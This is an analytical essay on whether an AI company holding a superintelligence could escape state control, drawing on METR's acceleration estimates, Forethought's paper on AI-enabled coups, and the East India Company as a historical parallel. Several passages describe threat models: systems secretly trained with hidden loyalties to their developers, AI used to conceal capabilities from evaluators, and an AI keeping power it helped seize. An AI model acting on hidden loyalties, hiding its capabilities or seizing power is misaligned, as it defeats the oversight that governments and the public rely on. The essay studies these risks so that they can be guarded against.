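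These numbers warrant caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

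Anthropic's employees gave a much larger number in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because of the survey's sample size.

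OpenAI's figures show less acceleration. On its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI reports for the whole frontier since late 2024. Progress at the two companies may differ, or their indexes may measure it differently. So far, the claim that research has doubled in speed is based on one company's figures.

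METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that its research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. This is possible, but the data cover only a short period, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

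If AI could do all of a company's work, the company would have plenty of workers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that by 2030 an AI developer could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. That seems high. A common but very uncertain estimate puts the brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. By that estimate, OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could have run 1.74 million copies, and could run about 140 million by the end of 2029 if it tripled every year. Running around the clock, 1.74 million copies would work as many hours as 8.5 million full-time employees.

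### Money, chips, power and land

A superintelligence could probably earn a lot of money, but that would not free the company from sanctions, because its banks and chip makers would still have to obey governments.

Chips would take longest to replace. TSMC had government support and decades of experience, yet its first advanced factory in Arizona, announced in May 2020, did not begin volume production until late 2024. At first it still sent the chips to Taiwan for packaging. A newcomer would also need EUV machines, each with more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. A superintelligence might design a simpler process and plan the construction much better, but the company would still have to build the factory, purify the chemicals and test the results. Nobody has a good estimate of how much time the superintelligence would save.

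A company that can't get new chips can still use its old ones for years, and better algorithms would make them more useful. If algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, the same chips could do nine times as much after two years. If AI doubled the pace of that progress, they could do 81 times as much. Commercial rivals with new chips might still overtake the company, but a chip embargo would limit the absolute capability of its system less than Huawei's experience suggests.

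A company can make its own electricity, as xAI did when it ran gas turbines at its first data centre in Memphis while waiting for a bigger grid connection. But the turbines still depended on gas from someone else's pipeline. Solar power needs no fuel, but a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 4 gigawatts of panels, because panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average. It would also need enough batteries to run through the night. The company would no longer depend on the grid, but its panels would cover roughly 100 square kilometres, about the area of Paris, and it could not hide or move a site that large.

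A superintelligence could not create land outside every state's territory, and operating at sea or in orbit has its own problems. It could defend the company's network against hackers and perhaps against foreign saboteurs, but it could not keep out police officers with a warrant unless it controlled machines that could use force.

Robots are important to any claim that AI could make a company self-sufficient. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. It accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Until then, a company with a superintelligence would have to employ people for physical work or persuade others to do it.

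### Becoming too useful to restrain

A company may not need to be self-sufficient if its government depends on its taxes. Suppose an AI company made a taxable profit of $2 trillion a year in the United States. At the current 21% rate, it would owe $420 billion, almost as much as the federal government collected in corporate income tax in the 2025 fiscal year. An official who wanted to close the company would have to explain how to replace that revenue.

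In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, a large employer there. Ireland went to court to avoid collecting the money. Apple also appealed, and both lost in 2024. The EU could overrule a government that had become too close to a company, but there is no equivalent authority above the United States.

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) see a similar danger in Singapore, where the technology industry accounted for 17.7% of GDP in 2024. They think this dependence could let AI companies resist strict oversight by threatening to relocate. But that industry is made up of many competing companies, and the threat would be much stronger if one company accounted for the same share.

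A government can also come to depend on a company for work that nobody else can do. In June 2025 President Trump quarrelled with Elon Musk and threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk said SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carried American astronauts to the space station, then withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided most were too important to the Defense Department and NASA to end.

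It was easier for the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic because it could buy models from other companies. If only one company had a superintelligence, the government would be in the position it was in with SpaceX, and probably a worse one. Forethought proposes buying from several independent developers. This costs more and means accepting weaker systems for some of the work, but it lets the government refuse any one developer's terms.

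Companies can try to influence the politicians who would restrain them. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the backers of a campaign group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that favours more regulation. As long as AI companies want different laws, their political spending partly cancels out, but a single dominant company would have no rival company spending against it.

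It is less clear how much AI would add to this influence. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November that AI persuasion did not seem to have improved much in 2026, partly because the companies were trying to avoid it. But even without being unusually persuasive, a superintelligence could help a company draft laws, find loopholes and choose which officials to approach.

Rose Hadshar, one of the Forethought paper's authors, thinks a small group could gain extreme power without breaking the constitution. In an interview, she describes a future in which elections, laws and the threat of strikes still exist but have little effect on people who control vast AI workforces. A government in that position could still legally order the company to stop, but it might never have the political strength to do so.

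A company might also get far ahead before its government noticed. Forethought pointed out in 2025 that no law required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and that a company might use AI to hide this from evaluators. California now requires summaries of some internal risks, but governments could still miss a company's progress. METR found that the risk report Anthropic published in August understated how much the company's research was accelerating. The models behind the acceleration were unreleased, so anyone who measured only the public ones would have missed much of it. Anthropic had invited METR in, but a company with something to hide would not do so.

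### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's paper is about small groups that might use advanced AI to seize control of a state. It considers company executives, military officers and heads of state. Its main argument is that rulers have always needed other people, who can refuse, resign or tell someone. If AI systems that obeyed one person did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, that person would no longer need other people's consent.

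The paper describes two other dangers. A developer might secretly train its systems to serve its own leaders, then sell them to a government that could not detect the hidden loyalty. Or a few people might keep exclusive access to a system far better than any other at planning, weapons research and hacking. A company could combine these advantages with a large industrial base. It might have built that base legally, and officials might not see it as a military threat until it was too late.

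All this requires AI far beyond what exists now, and most of the routes to a military coup also require armies to rely widely on fully autonomous weapons. Forethought still gives historical reasons to take the risk seriously. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some carried out by only a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. But coup attempts were rare in mature democracies, because soldiers expected one another to stay loyal. That protection would disappear only if machines replaced many of those soldiers.

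One critic objected that a leader who staged a coup with AI would have to trust the system completely, and would have no people left who could restrain it. If the system had goals of its own, it might keep the power it had seized. This risk should alarm a sensible executive, but it would not stop one who thought the system was loyal, and people who want absolute power are not always careful.

The paper's argument also depends heavily on one company having a lead over the others. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored one point below GPT-6.2 Astra and four below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to Mowshowitz. If a company turned against its government, the government would therefore have nearly equal systems from the company's rivals. Forethought accepts that the danger is greater with a single leader, and expects faster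 AI research and rising costs to reduce the number of competitors. Public scores also leave out models that companies haven't released.

Forethought recommends that AI systems obey the law rather than any one leader, that outside auditors check them for hidden loyalties, and that security measures apply to senior executives too. Its advice on military AI conflicts with what armies want. A system that refuses illegal orders makes a coup harder, but the court that upheld Anthropic's exclusion accepted that a model trained to refuse some tasks could be a supply risk. A government that insists on complete obedience from its AI removes a protection against its own officials and against a developer who has secretly gained control of the system.

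### The East India Company

The English East India Company was a private company that acquired an army and a territory. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Later charters let it raise troops and make war. In 1765, after the Company defeated its rivals in Bengal, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes from tens of millions of people there. By the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 soldiers, by common estimates about twice as many as the British army.

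The British state began to regain control when the Company ran out of money. In 1772, after a famine in Bengal and a banking crisis in London, the Company asked the government for help. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act. The Act appointed a governor-general and council in Bengal and made the directors show ministers their letters about revenue, government and war.

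The Company still had enough political influence to help defeat a stricter law. In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed to hand the Company's government of India to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Company campaigned against the bill, George III told the Lords that he would regard its supporters as enemies, and Fox's government fell. William Pitt's milder Act of 1784 created a board of ministers with power over the Company's political and military decisions, but let the directors keep control of trade and most appointments.

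The 1784 Act declared conquest in India contrary to the nation's wish, honour and policy, but the East India Company went on to conquer most of the subcontinent. A letter took about six months to get from London to Calcutta, so officials in India could start a war before ministers knew that one was likely. Parliament did not end the Company's rule until 1858, after a great rebellion and 85 years after the first Act regulating the Company. The Crown then took over its territory and army.

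The East India Company was stronger than many states in India but never stronger than Britain. Its directors and shareholders lived in London, its British officers were the king's subjects, and it had to ask Parliament to renew its charter. An AI company would have similar ties to the United States. Such a company might be far more dangerous to a small host state, which would have no comparable power over its owners.

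A company with a superintelligence might never need a rescue loan, so its home state shouldn't wait for a financial crisis to gain control. Britain's experience with the East India Company also suggests that a state can regain formal control long before it can stop what the company does. That delay mattered greatly to the people of Bengal, who had no vote.

### Are technology companies already sovereign?

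Political scientists have argued for years about whether technology companies have become something like states. Singh and Reuel write that Ian Bremmer and Vili Lehdonvirta describe these companies as a new kind of geopolitical actor with almost sovereign power over digital life. A platform makes rules, decides disputes and can expel people from a market they depend on. Lehdonvirta compares platform owners to autocrats whose users have little say.

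Susana Coroado is more sceptical. As Singh and Reuel summarise her argument, large technology companies probably won't replace states, because companies with economic power don't necessarily seek political power, and one can't simply substitute for the other. But she thinks great wealth may let companies capture, subdue or ignore political institutions. Her view seems closer to the evidence. Ireland and the United States remained sovereign in their dealings with Apple and SpaceX but were reluctant to use their power.

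China has shown how quickly a state can act when it is willing. In November 2020, days after the billionaire Jack Ma criticised financial regulators, China stopped his payments company Ant Group from listing its shares, two days before what would have been the largest listing in history. Ant had about a billion users but could not overrule the regulators.

Singh and Reuel object to treating the relationship between states and AI companies as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Governments subsidise AI companies, protect them from competition law and help them get electricity, while the companies supply surveillance and weapons. This helps explain how a company could become powerful without defying any government. A government may build up a national champion for good reasons and later find that it cannot replace the company. But Singh and Reuel's cases come only from large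 powers, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen if such a company moved to a country it could dominate.

### What states would still control

Singh and Reuel note that a state can cut an AI company off from the electricity grid, or threaten to. A data centre's backup generators typically have fuel for a day or two. Police can also enter the building, and courts can order the owner to hand over control. None of these steps requires officials to understand the model, but the steps would work less well if the company had already copied the model's weights abroad.

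The people who run the company are also citizens with families and legal duties. An employee can warn the government, refuse an order or let inspectors in. This check on the company still exists at OpenAI and Anthropic because people still direct the research, but it would weaken as AI replaced them. To preserve it, a state could require several named people to approve any large training run or transfer of model weights, and would need to protect them by law from dismissal.

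States can use advanced AI too. An American agency could use one company's model to examine another company's code, search its network traffic for a hidden copy of its model, or plan how to take over a data centre safely. Rival companies would have good reason to help. This defence depends on how far the best system is ahead of the next best, and on the government having access to the next best system before it is needed.

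### How fast states act

METR's estimate allows a rough comparison between the speed of states and that of AI research. The third column of the table multiplies the time each measure took by 1.9, the acceleration on Anthropic's index. The result is how long a company would have needed, at the earlier pace, to make the progress it would make in that time at Anthropic's present speed.

| State action | Time needed | Progress in that time, at the earlier pace |
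|---|---|---|
| US export order on two Anthropic models, letter to shutdown | Hours | Less than a day |
| Dutch order on Nexperia, to removal of the chief executive | About a week | About 2 weeks |
| US ban on ZTE, to the end of its main operations | Less than 4 weeks | Less than 8 weeks |
| China's review of Manus, announcement of sale to order to undo it | 119 days | 7 months |
| Anthropic's exclusion from US military work, formal finding to appeal ruling | 206 days | 13 months |
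| Matching US, Dutch and Japanese controls on chip-making equipment | 11 months | 21 months |
| US measures against Huawei, first listing to end of TSMC deliveries | 16 months | 30 months |
| EU AI Act, proposal to powers over general-purpose models | More than 5 years | About 10 years |
| TikTok, first US order to new ownership | More than 5 years | About 10 years |

For the actions at the top, officials already had the power they needed and the company depended on their country. The actions lower down needed a court, a legislature or other governments. During roughly the 206 days of the military case, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the shorter research tasks.

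The third column is only a rough guide. With METR's confidence interval, the 13 months in the military case could be from 10 to 19, and the ten-year figures assume that one company's recent pace would continue for years. Index points also don't measure power over a state. Doubling software progress does not halve the time it takes to build a power station, and research stops if somebody turns off the computers. But a government that planned to spend seven months reviewing a case would need to freeze the company's systems first, or its decision could be about a model that was already obsolete.

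The table also leaves out the time before a government knows it has a reason to act. The first of three recent unreleased models in METR's report finished training in July 2026, and the public learned about it on 5 November.
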